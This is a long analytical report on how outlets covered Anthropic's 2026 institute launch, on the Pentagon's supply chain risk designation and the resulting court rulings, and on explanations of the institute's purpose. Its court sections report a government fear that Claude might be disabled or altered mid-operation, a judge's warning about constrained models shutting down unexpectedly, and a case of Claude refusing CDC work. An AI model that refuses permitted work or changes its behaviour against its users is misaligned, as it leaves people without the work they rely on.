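Axios framed the news as Anthropic's expansion in Washington "ahead of the midterms", the congressional elections of November 2026. It presented Anthropic as one of several AI companies spending heavily to influence policy. It mentioned "intense scrutiny from the Trump administration" only in its last paragraph, and did not mention the Pentagon, the designation or the lawsuits.

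A month earlier, Axios had reported the Pentagon's threat to cut Anthropic off, so it knew about the dispute, and its regular readers probably did too. But its story was about a company seeking influence in Washington, and "scrutiny" understates the president's recent order that every federal agency stop using that company's products.

The story was based on "company plans shared with Axios" and quoted only Heck and an Anthropic spokesperson. Anthropic may therefore have encouraged the election angle, though there is no evidence that it asked for it. The angle was also not new, since Axios had reported in September 2025 that Clark expected AI to be a huge issue in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election.

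The Decoder, a German site, mentioned the dispute only in its final paragraph, writing that the launch came "at a turbulent time for the company". Help Net Security's *Anthropic forms institute to study long-term AI risks facing society* also ends with the government's suspension of Claude and Anthropic's lawsuit. Neither outlet suggested that these events were connected to the institute.

The technology site eWeek explained the launch without referring to the dispute. In *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI's Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*, Ekpotu (2026) asked "Why now?" and first cited Anthropic's forecast of rapid AI progress. Ekpotu then mentioned the company's earlier warnings to the White House and the recent resignation of Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic who had warned that "the world is in peril". Ekpotu wrote that the institute "seems to be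 a response to that". The dispute appears only in a link at the bottom of the page, to a story about Microsoft's support for Anthropic.

Ekpotu's theory about the resignation is no better supported than the theory that Anthropic was responding to the Pentagon, since both rest on one event coming shortly before another. Anthropic was in the news so often in early 2026 that a writer could have found a recent event to explain almost anything the company did.

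Several outlets did not mention the dispute, including SiliconANGLE in the United States and Techzine in the Netherlands. In India, Business Today (2026) attributed the launch to the breakthroughs Anthropic expected over the next two years. In Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI*, John K. Waters summarized Anthropic's blog post, attributed almost every paragraph to the company, and referred readers to its blog for more. THE Journal published the same text as *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026).

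The writers probably omitted the dispute more because they were summarizing a post that does not mention the Pentagon than because they judged the dispute irrelevant. Help Net Security also took nearly all its material from the post, but it added a paragraph about the dispute.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* covered the launch separately from the dispute. Its title named the Department of War and Anthropic, but the institute got only one line in a list of other news, which left little room for context. That line appeared under the heading "Civil Society", although the institute is part of a company.

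The table compares the launch reports. It leaves out sites that mainly repackaged The Verge's or Axios' story.

| Outlet | Date (2026) | Where the dispute appears | Reason given for the launch | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge, Field | 11 March | Headline and first sentence | Pace of AI progress, according to Clark | Jack Clark |
| Engadget | 11 March | Headline and opening | None for the institute; influence on policy for the Washington office | None |
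| CIO | 11 March | First sentence and much of the body | None; timing "probably coincidental" | Andrew Gamino-Cheong of Trustible |
| Inshorts, Agarwal | 11 March | Headline and last sentence | None | None |
| Axios | 11 March | Last paragraph, as "scrutiny" only | Influence on AI policy, ahead of the midterms | Statements from Heck and a spokesperson |
| The Decoder | March | Last paragraph | None | None; quotes Clark from The Verge |
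| Help Net Security | March | Last paragraph | Rapid AI progress | None |
| eWeek, Ekpotu | 13 March | Link only | Rapid AI progress; earlier warnings and a researcher's resignation | None |
| SiliconANGLE | 11 March | Absent | None beyond studying AI's risks | None |
| Techzine | By 12 March | Absent | None beyond sharing research on AI's effects | None |
| Business Today | 11 March | Absent | Breakthroughs expected within two years | None |
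| Campus Technology and THE Journal | 16 March | Absent | Accelerating AI progress | None |

The dispute appears in the headline or opening in four of the 12 rows and is absent from another four. These counts do not estimate how the press as a whole divided, because the sample is small, was selected by availability, and includes no wire service or national US newspaper. The coverage also does not divide neatly by country, since Indian outlets appear in both groups.

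The table also covers only what the outlets printed. Someone who had followed the blacklisting for two weeks would not have needed SiliconANGLE to mention it, and a reader of The Verge may have taken "amid" to mean only that the launch and the dispute happened at the same time.

### The Verge and SiliconANGLE

The Verge and SiliconANGLE published very different stories on the same day, though they reported mostly the same facts. Both named the three research teams, the three founding hires, Clark's new title, Heck's promotion and the Washington office. The difference between the stories did not depend on factual errors.

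Field began by describing a company in trouble that was "shaking up its C-suite and research initiatives", then asked whether Anthropic could afford the institute. In court filings that Field cited, Anthropic said it had earned more than $5 billion to date and spent $10 billion on training and running its models. It also said the government's measures put at least hundreds of millions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk, and possibly several billion. Clark said he had "no concerns" about paying for long-term research under these conditions. Field also asked what would happen if the researchers found something that made Anthropic look bad, pointing out that many technology companies favour transparency only until it hurts business.

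SiliconANGLE opened by describing the institute as "a business unit tasked with studying the risks posed by artificial intelligence". It then described the teams' recent work, including a February study of when and why workers let AI agents complete tasks without supervision. It presented the launch as Anthropic reorganising its research and hiring more people to do it. The article mentioned no threat to the company's income, so there was no reason to ask about money.

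The two stories also described the new staff differently. Field mentioned that Hitzig had left OpenAI over advertising, which suits a story about principles and commercial pressure. SiliconANGLE called her a former OpenAI researcher and quoted Anthropic's description of her new job.

Field's interest in the dispute also led Clark to comment on it on launch day. SiliconANGLE left out both Anthropic's suit against the government and Clark's account of the earlier planning, so its readers lacked evidence for both sides.

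The Verge's article is more useful than SiliconANGLE's to someone wondering whether the institute will have enough money or the freedom to publish, but it gives the Pentagon too much prominence, since the reporting established only that the launch and the dispute happened close together. SiliconANGLE covered the research better, although it described the Frontier Red Team as a cybersecurity group and left out its work on biology and autonomous AI.

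### How the wording spread

Other sites ran headlines similar to The Verge's the same day. AIChief's *Anthropic Launches Think Tank Amid Pentagon Blacklist Battle* credited The Verge with the original report, and its opening reworded Field's story almost sentence by sentence. WireByte's *Anthropic Launches AI Think Tank Amid Pentagon Dispute* (2026) used a picture from The Verge. Its summary replaced "amid" with "follows", which made simultaneous events sound sequential.

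A second news report is independent evidence of a connection between the launch and the dispute only if its writer had another source, such as an interview or a document, or at least checked the first report. Rewrites of Field's story rely on Field's judgement and one interview with Clark, so AIChief's article would repeat any mistake Field had made. A reader who searched for news of the launch would see a row of headlines about the Pentagon and might wrongly conclude that several newsrooms had found the connection independently.

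Agarwal's item is harder to classify. It has the same "amid Pentagon dispute" wording as WireByte's headline, but "amid" is common in headlines and the lawsuit was public knowledge, so Agarwal could easily have made the connection without reading The Verge.

The Daily Perspective, a site that has since closed, published two articles about the launch on 11 March under the names of AI "editorial personas". An AI system generated the text, with what the site called editorial quality controls. *Anthropic expands DC footprint amid Pentagon standoff* (2026) lists the same subjects for the policy team as Field does, in the same order. Both lists begin with national security, which Anthropic's post does not list. The article almost certainly drew on The Verge, directly or through another rewrite.

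Both articles make much stronger claims about Anthropic's motive than Field does. The first describes the launch and the Washington expansion as "a deliberate strategy to weather the current political storm". The second, *Anthropic's Strategic Retrenchment Amid Pentagon Crisis* (2026), claims that the timing "reflects the gravity of the crisis" and that the company was preparing for a long standoff. Neither supports these claims with an interview about the launch or an internal document. The second also gives the number of Anthropic's co-founders as four, when there were seven.

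The articles that most confidently said Anthropic launched the institute because of the dispute had no original reporting. Neither Field nor Engadget said the dispute caused the launch, and CIO said it probably had not.

The shorter versions also left out the part of Field's story that counted against a connection, Clark's statement that the institute had been in preparation for a while. Agarwal and both Daily Perspective articles mentioned the dispute but not this statement. The Decoder, which listed The Verge as a source, quoted Clark on funding but left out what he said about timing.

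Copying also increased the number of reports that did not mention the Pentagon. Techzine described the same Firefox project as SiliconANGLE, followed by the same study of AI agents and the same details about the Economic Index, none of which were in Anthropic's post. It very probably worked from SiliconANGLE's story. Techzine also wrongly called Clark "head of public affairs", a title that suggests lobbying, when he had just given up that side of the company's work. Campus Technology and THE Journal ran the same text, so they count as one report.

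A phrase can appear in many search results and still have reached few readers beyond those of the original story. AIChief's rewrite, for example, displayed a count of 115 views.

### Had the policy team already tripled?

The outlets also disagreed about the growth of Anthropic's policy team. Axios reported that Anthropic "is tripling its policy team", while Field wrote, citing the company, that the team "tripled in size in 2025". Anthropic wrote in its post only that it was expanding the team, and SiliconANGLE also gave no figure.

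Both statements could be true. For example, a team of 10 people at the start of 2025 could have grown to 30 by the end of the year and be on its way to 90. The two outlets may also have been counting different people. Axios reported the figure together with the plan for a permanent Washington office and may have meant the staff there, whereas Field referred to the whole public policy team, which also works outside the United States. Or one of them may have misunderstood the company, perhaps by treating growth already under way as a new plan. Field's version is more precise because it gives a year and a source for the claim. But neither outlet published a headcount, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

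Other sites repeated whichever version they had read. Engadget credited Axios and said the team was tripling. ChainCatcher's *Anthropic will open a permanent office in Washington* (2026), a cryptocurrency site's summary of the Axios story, said that Anthropic "will triple" the team. The Daily Perspective printed both versions in one article without explaining the difference. It said that Anthropic was "simultaneously tripling" the team during its court battles, and several paragraphs later that the team had tripled in 2025.

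The difference matters because the expansion helped make the announcement look like a response to the Pentagon. If Field is right, the team had already tripled two months before the blacklisting, so the blacklisting cannot have caused that growth. If Axios was describing new hiring, most of the growth was still to come when Anthropic went to court, and it seems more natural that Engadget put the two in one headline. Even then, Anthropic could have planned the hiring before the dispute became public, as it had planned the Washington office. All of these figures are for Heck's team, which was not part of the institute.

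## What the court records show

At 11:15 p.m. on 11 March, the day Anthropic announced the institute, its lawyers asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The shared date is weak evidence that the filing and the launch were connected. Anthropic had received the designation only a week earlier, and a delay in requesting an emergency order weakens a company's claim that there is an emergency.

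The rulings that followed are about the government's motives, not Anthropic's, but they matter for the institute because the judges had to decide whether the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dangers of AI.

### The money at stake

In its March filings, Anthropic said its revenue to date was more than $5 billion. Thompson reported annual recurring revenue of more than $20 billion for the same month, a figure that projected current sales over a full year. The two figures are far apart because Anthropic had grown so fast that it had made most of its sales recently.

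Anthropic estimated that between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue was at risk. At its March sales rate, the low end would have been a modest setback and the high end more than a tenth of a year's revenue. The range was probably so wide because nobody knew how contractors would react to Hegseth's post.

Anthropic later gave more detail, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised in August. If the measures took full effect, the company expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, as had investors. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year to Anthropic, had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its non-defence work for the Food and Drug Administration.

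These estimates come from Anthropic, the plaintiff, which had a reason to emphasise the worst case because it needed to show serious harm to win an emergency order.

The government responded by citing news reports from April and June about Anthropic's growing revenue. Judge Rita Lin thought the reports proved little, because by then she had blocked most of the measures. A company can also gain many customers and still have fewer than it would otherwise have had. But the growth suggests that the measures still in force in the spring were not crippling the company.

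In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that customers had withdrawn billions of dollars in business because of the designation, and that its reputation had suffered shortly before a planned stock market listing. The claimed loss matches the top of the March forecast, but both come from Anthropic. Total revenue is not enough to test the claim, because the loss depends on what customers would have bought without the designation.

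### The San Francisco case

Anthropic made five claims in its San Francisco complaint. It argued that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, had penalised it without notice or a hearing, and had gone beyond what Section 3252 allows. It also argued that the president had no authority for his order and that the agencies had no legal basis for carrying it out.

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, two days after the hearing and 15 days after the institute's launch. Fortune (2026) reported that she blocked both the Pentagon's label and Trump's order to the agencies. Her order restored the status quo before Trump's post of 27 February. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop the department from lawfully changing suppliers.

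She relied heavily on the four-page memorandum that Emil Michael signed on 2 March. Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic rose in stages, first when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it supposedly asked for a role in approving operations. In his account, it rose further when Anthropic used the negotiations for its own "public relations" and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and finally when its leaders questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

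The government gave Anthropic the memo only after the company had sued. So when Anthropic announced the Institute to inform the public about AI, it probably did not know that a Pentagon official had cited its public statements as a reason to consider it a security risk.

For Lin, the complaint about the press showed what the government was punishing. She called the punishment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). At that stage she had to decide only whether Anthropic was likely to win. Lin also found that Congress had aimed Section 3252 at covert sabotage, not contract disputes, according to an analysis published by Chambers, a legal directory.

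### Lin's final ruling

Lin made her final ruling on 27 August, after a hearing on 30 July. Under the test that applies in California's federal courts, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If Anthropic showed all three, the government had to prove that it would have done the same even without the speech.

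The government argued that nothing said in connection with a contract negotiation counted as protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI. Lin considered this a subject of great public concern, and the government did not contest that.

On that point Lin also cited briefs from outsiders. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies said the measures discouraged professional debate about the risks of advanced AI among the people who understood the technology best. Trade associations for government contractors wrote that their members feared the same treatment. The AI employees' brief is more persuasive on safety research, since some of them worked for Anthropic's competitors and had no obvious commercial reason to help it. But both groups mainly described fears and gave Lin little evidence that anyone had stopped speaking.

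Anthropic kept speaking publicly, as the launch of the institute shows. That doesn't defeat its claim, because the test is how an ordinary person would react. A company worth many billions of dollars, with lawyers in two courts, can withstand more pressure than most.

The third point, motive, was the most disputed. Lin noted that Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and that he and Trump had announced the punishment on social media before the Pentagon made any formal findings. Both men accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which she took to mean applying public pressure. That reading is debatable, because Trump complained in the same sentence that Anthropic wanted to make the department obey its terms of service, which sounds more like an objection to the contract. Michael's memo is better evidence for her view, because he listed the company's conduct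 in the press among his reasons.

The government also failed to persuade Lin that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had cleared the company for secret work and praised its product. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. Government lawyers argued in a later filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. From this, she concluded that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved the company.

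But in his ultimatum of 24 February, Hegseth threatened the designation only if Anthropic refused "all lawful uses", which implies that agreeing would have prevented it. In their later argument, the government's lawyers may have been trying to find a stronger justification than the one Hegseth had in mind.

Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government did not dispute this. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin replied that a supplier does not become a potential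 saboteur by arguing openly about its contract.

The government also made procedural errors. The law requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but they discussed no milder measures. Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government labelled it an adversary. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favour of a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

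Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no part in the ban or had taken only temporary steps.

Anthropic welcomed the decision and said it wanted to work productively with the government, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agreed with Lin that invoking national security should not end a court's review, but objected that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His objection does not explain why the Treasury also had to stop using Claude.

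### The Washington case

The D.C. Circuit took a different view from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who also decided the case in September, issued the *Order* (2026). They weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during the war with Iran.

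A court deciding on a stay considers who would suffer more while the case continues, as well as who is likely to win. The April order therefore did not establish that the designation was lawful, and the judges agreed to hear the case quickly. But they had already described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for Hegseth's determination, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Two of the three judges later relied on that explanation to reject the free speech claim.

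Nearly all the outside briefs on the docket supported Anthropic. They came from 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only Thayer's brief supported the government. The imbalance shows how widely the case worried people outside the company.

At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas and Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quoted Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions would apply equally to models from OpenAI or Google, as the government conceded in San Francisco, so unpredictability alone cannot explain why the Pentagon designated only Anthropic.

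Henderson criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing. Her two colleagues asked whether a court could second-guess it at all.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the main reasons were that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covered.

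Reuters quoted his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. On his reading, a supplier such as Anthropic could create that risk without deliberate sabotage, by restricting its product and refusing to remove the restrictions.

Lin had found different facts about those restrictions. In the record before her, the clearest example of Claude refusing government work came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On the Pentagon's version, the red lines were only promises in a contract, and the monitoring software could not stop the model from answering. Claude might still refuse a request because of its training, so the majority's concern had some basis, but a failure in the commercial version is weak evidence of how the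 Pentagon's version would behave.

The majority also rejected the free speech claim. Law professor Eugene Volokh published the majority's reasoning in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Katsas accepted that the Constitution "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion had harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion.

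Katsas's argument was mostly about timing. Anthropic had advocated restrictions since it was founded, and the Pentagon had still signed the July 2025 agreement with it. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and acted only after he gave his final refusal on 26 February. Katsas said the insults in Hegseth's post were a poor guide to whether a decision is lawful, and pointed out that the post also repeated Hegseth's demand for unrestricted access.

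Anthropic had also complained that the procedure was unfair. The majority answered that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. In June, Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on a request to reconsider. The judges later combined the company's second petition with the first.

Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quoted her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Because that reading was enough to decide the case for Anthropic, she did not consider free speech. The clearinghouse's summary mistakenly states that she said Anthropic fit the definition.

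The judges split only partly along party lines. President Biden appointed Lin, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that Trump appointed the appeal judges Katsas and Rao. But Henderson, also a Republican appointee, reached much the same conclusion as Lin about openly stated restrictions.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different government actions, so one could find Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk unlawful while the other found its designation lawful.

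| Government action | Court | First ruling | Final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | San Francisco | Blocked, 26 March | Unlawful, 27 August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | San Francisco | Blocked, 26 March | Unlawful, 27 August |
| Section 3252 designation | San Francisco | Blocked, 26 March | Unlawful, 27 August |
| FASCSA designation | Washington | Left in force, 8 April | Upheld, 25 September |

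Neither Judge Lin's court nor the D.C. Circuit can overrule the other. Appeals of Lin's rulings go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Lin could not cancel the FASCSA designation, and the D.C. Circuit's decision left her ruling in place.

The statutes also differ in that Section 3252 concerns what an "adversary" might do to a national security system, while FASCSA refers to "any person". Lin emphasized the word "adversary", which a court applying FASCSA does not have to consider. When the courts first disagreed in the spring, AEI also cited the two laws as part of the explanation.

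The two courts also reviewed different ranges of government action. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin also reviewed an order to every federal agency and a ban on unrelated private business, which the government admitted had no basis in any statute. Those two measures are much easier to see as punishment, because they did nothing to protect a weapons system from a faulty model.

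The courts also placed the burden of proof on different sides. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted even if Anthropic had kept quiet, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. The difference mattered because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms and publicly criticised them in the same few weeks. Nobody can know what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused only in private, so the side with the burden of proof was likely to lose.

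Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued in March that retaliating against a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically retaliation for speech. But it described the attacks on Anthropic's "woke" views and "sanctimonious rhetoric" as near-admissions that the company's opinions were part of the reason for the retaliation.

The judges disagreed about the facts. Katsas thought the dispute was essentially contractual, while Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic. Each view explains part of what happened well. Anthropic's refusal best explains why the Pentagon acted at the end of February, since Hegseth had set a deadline and Anthropic let it pass. It is a much weaker explanation for why the government went so far beyond cancelling a contract. The publicity and the anger it caused probably explain some of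 that.

### The dispute up to December

The rulings kept Claude out of Pentagon work but left it available elsewhere in government. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported in April that the label still in force stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Lin's injunction prevented the other agencies from enforcing Trump's ban.

Parts of the government were soon interested in Anthropic again. On 7 April, the day before the company lost its request for a stay, it announced a project to use Mythos, a powerful new model, to defend against cyberattacks. On 17 April, Amodei had what Anthropic called productive talks with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. She saw this as further evidence that the government did not consider the company a saboteur. The agency's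 use of Mythos might also mean that officials disagreed with each other, or that the model was too useful to give up.

The Pentagon nevertheless kept removing Claude. The order of 5 March allowed 180 days for this, which ran out on 1 September. The BBC reported in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, and the removal extended to Maven Smart System, military software made by the data company Palantir. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on those systems, because no judge has ordered the Pentagon to buy it.

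Hegseth celebrated the September decision by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk" on X. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

The government appealed against Lin's March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency order to lift it. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. ABC News reported on 25 September that Lin's August decision remained in effect.

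### What the rulings mean for the institute

All the government actions in the two cases came before the institute opened, so neither case concerned its work. Lin wrote in her account of the facts that Anthropic regularly publishes research on the social effects of AI, but she did not mention the institute. The rest of this section is therefore inference from the judges' reasoning.

Both courts, including the one that ruled against Anthropic, agreed that the Constitution protects the company's public advocacy on AI safety. That protection covers much of what the institute was set up to publish, including research that embarrasses the government.

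The protection is less useful when the institute studies a subject that is also in a contract dispute. Suppose its researchers publish a study of AI surveillance while Anthropic is refusing to let an agency use Claude for surveillance. If the agency then excludes the company, Anthropic will blame the study and the agency will cite the refusal. Under Lin's approach, hostile references to the study in the agency's files could be enough to make the government justify the exclusion. Under Katsas's approach, Anthropic would have to show that the refusal was not the real cause.

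The institute's technical findings create a different problem. If the Frontier Red Team honestly reported that Claude was unreliable, the Pentagon could cite the report as evidence that Claude is a risk. It would often be right to, because a buyer is entitled to consider a product's known faults. But other AI companies' models have faults too, and a government that considered only published faults would penalise the company that published the most.

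Smaller companies may take a stronger warning from the case than Anthropic did. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic argued the principles at stake affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. During oral argument in San Francisco, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Katsas's opinion does not endorse ending contracts for that reason, since he treated advocacy as protected, but a contractor with less money than Anthropic might not want to test the question in court.

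If the Pentagon used FASCSA again after a dispute over the institute's work, Anthropic would have to return to the D.C. Circuit. Katsas's opinion is binding there unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

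## Competing explanations of the Institute's purpose

Few people have argued about the institute itself, and no named critic or defender appears to have published a sustained case for or against it. Lawyers, scholars and think tanks that wrote about Anthropic in spring 2026 concentrated on the Pentagon dispute, and in the autumn attention moved to the company's stock market listing. In Brookings' *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026), a podcast published 12 days after the launch, two fellows discussed how the feud would affect public trust in AI, but they focused on surveillance law, weapons and the designation rather than the institute.

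Explanations of the institute's purpose come mostly from journalists who covered the launch, from Anthropic, and from critics of the company whose arguments also apply to the institute, though some of them wrote before it existed. The four explanations are that Anthropic wanted legitimacy while the government was attacking it, that the institute serves the company's lobbying, that fast AI progress made public-interest research urgent, and that research earns customers' trust.

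### Legitimacy under attack

Among the named writers who covered the launch, Field came closest to this explanation, though without saying outright that the dispute was the reason.

There is still a reasonable case for this explanation. A research body staffed by respected economists answers Sacks's charge of fearmongering better than a press release, because it lets the company argue that its warnings rest on evidence. Public sympathy was also valuable to the company that month. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, said that downloads of Claude rose sharply after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal.

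Apart from the evidence of earlier recruitment, the main objection is that an institute is a slow and poorly suited response to a procurement decision. Studies of jobs and AI progress could not get the designation lifted. The institute also did not make the dispute its subject afterwards. *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, the research agenda Anthropic (2026) published on 7 May, lists dozens of questions. One is whether AI will make surveillance cheaper, more effective or both, and another touches on AI in military command systems. None is specifically about fully autonomous weapons.

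### An arm of the Washington effort

Axios presented the institute as part of a push for influence before the midterms. Anthropic added to that push on 3 April, three weeks after the launch, by registering AnthroPAC, a political action committee that can give money to candidates for federal office. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), AnthroPAC will support both parties with voluntary employee contributions, which federal law caps at $5,000 per person per year. Many large corporations have such a committee. Wirtschafter said that Anthropic had also been donating to committees that opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws.

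By October the company had drafted an AI bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Some of Anthropic's wording fits this explanation. On the institute's website, Anthropic describes the institute's purpose as "to understand and shape" the consequences of powerful AI, which goes beyond observing them. On its *Economics* page, Anthropic promises "reliable data to guide policy". A company that supplies the data and also lobbies on the policy benefits from both activities.

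Anton Leicht gave the most careful version of the worry in *Anthropic Against Itself*, published in late 2025, before the institute existed. He argued that Anthropic's research and advocacy were damaging each other. Opponents discount findings from a company with a policy agenda, which gives the company a reason to publish even more alarming findings to compensate. Leicht did not think Anthropic was fearmongering as a strategy, since anyone who honestly believes a technology is dangerous will expect more information to strengthen the case for regulating it. But he thought it hardly matters whether Anthropic really exaggerates, because its opponents can say that it does.

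The same argument is the best objection to treating the institute as a lobbying arm. Research is useful to lobbyists only while people believe it, so a company that wants influence has good reason to keep its researchers separate from its lobbyists. Anthropic partly did this when it moved Clark out of public policy. No source connects AnthroPAC to the institute.

Leicht wanted Anthropic to go further and cut back its politics to protect its standing as a source of information. Anthropic instead expanded both its political activity and its work as a source of information, and Clark, the head of its research body, remained one of its main political voices. In a June interview for Reason, *Is AI Really Taking All the Jobs?*, Nick Gillespie (2026) introduced Clark as head of the new institute. The two spent about half an hour largely on military uses of AI, the red lines, regulation and politics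 before reaching recursive self-improvement. Gillespie chose the questions, but listeners heard the institute's head defend the company's position in a fight with the government.

### Research made urgent by fast progress

Anthropic says it created the Institute because AI is advancing very quickly and the companies building it can see effects that nobody else can. The company had long argued that good safety research requires close contact with the most capable systems. In the May agenda, it extended that argument to research on security, the economy and society, and gave the example of its own workplace, where it could already see software engineering changing radically.

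Leicht makes the best case for this idea, despite his doubts about Anthropic's politics. He argued that debates about AI and jobs keep stalling because nobody knows what is happening. He also thought a leading AI developer was one of the few organisations that could credibly raise the alarm after a near miss. It can trace an attack to its own model, which outsiders often cannot, and it has a commercial reason to avoid false alarms. This matters more if companies keep their strongest models for internal use, where outsiders cannot study them at all.

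Ivan Sascha Sheehan, a dean at the University of Baltimore, was less trusting in *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026). Writing in February, he pointed out that the company warning of catastrophic job losses was also selling the technology that threatened the jobs. He allowed that Anthropic might be more earnest than its rivals, but thought its moral urgency called for scrutiny because it suited the company's profits so well. That is a fair point, but a convenient belief can still be true, so his argument is a reason to check the findings rather than reject them.

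A harder objection is that urgency is a reason to release the information quickly, but doesn't explain why the people analysing it should work for Anthropic. The company could have funded an outside institute. Barbara Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it has since pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Anthropic would probably answer that outsiders would lack daily contact with its staff and unreleased models, but it could give them some of that access.

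### Research that sells

Clark himself gave the commercial explanation. He told Field that much of what the institute could produce was research "that help[s] businesses trust us", and that Anthropic had always seen its safety spending as "a profit center".

In *Berkeley Law professor*, an article for Fortune, Stavros Gadinis (2026) explained why this could work as a business. A chatbot that depends on advertising earns more when people spend longer talking to it, which rewards a less restrained product. Anthropic has pledged to keep Claude free of advertising, and its biggest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, which want predictable software and a supplier they can believe. The institute's research also feeds directly into what Anthropic sells. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that the team uses what it learns "to improve our models and products".

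But this explanation fits some of the work much better than the rest. A bank choosing an AI model cares how often it fails and whether hackers can misuse it. The May agenda also covers how the law should treat an AI agent that nobody supervises and how societies would cope if paid work became less central to people's lives, which a bank has much less reason to care about. Some of the planned research could even put customers off, such as the study of whether people who rely on AI lose their ability to think critically. And Clark's remark about profit was about studying and reporting on the safety of Anthropic's systems, which is only part of the institute's work.

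### How to tell them apart

The table lists what each explanation implies the institute would do after March. These predictions are inferences from the arguments, since none of their proponents proposed a test.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy under attack | Work on surveillance and military AI, publicity around court rulings, and less investment once the dispute fades | Steady growth and publishing on subjects unrelated to the Pentagon |
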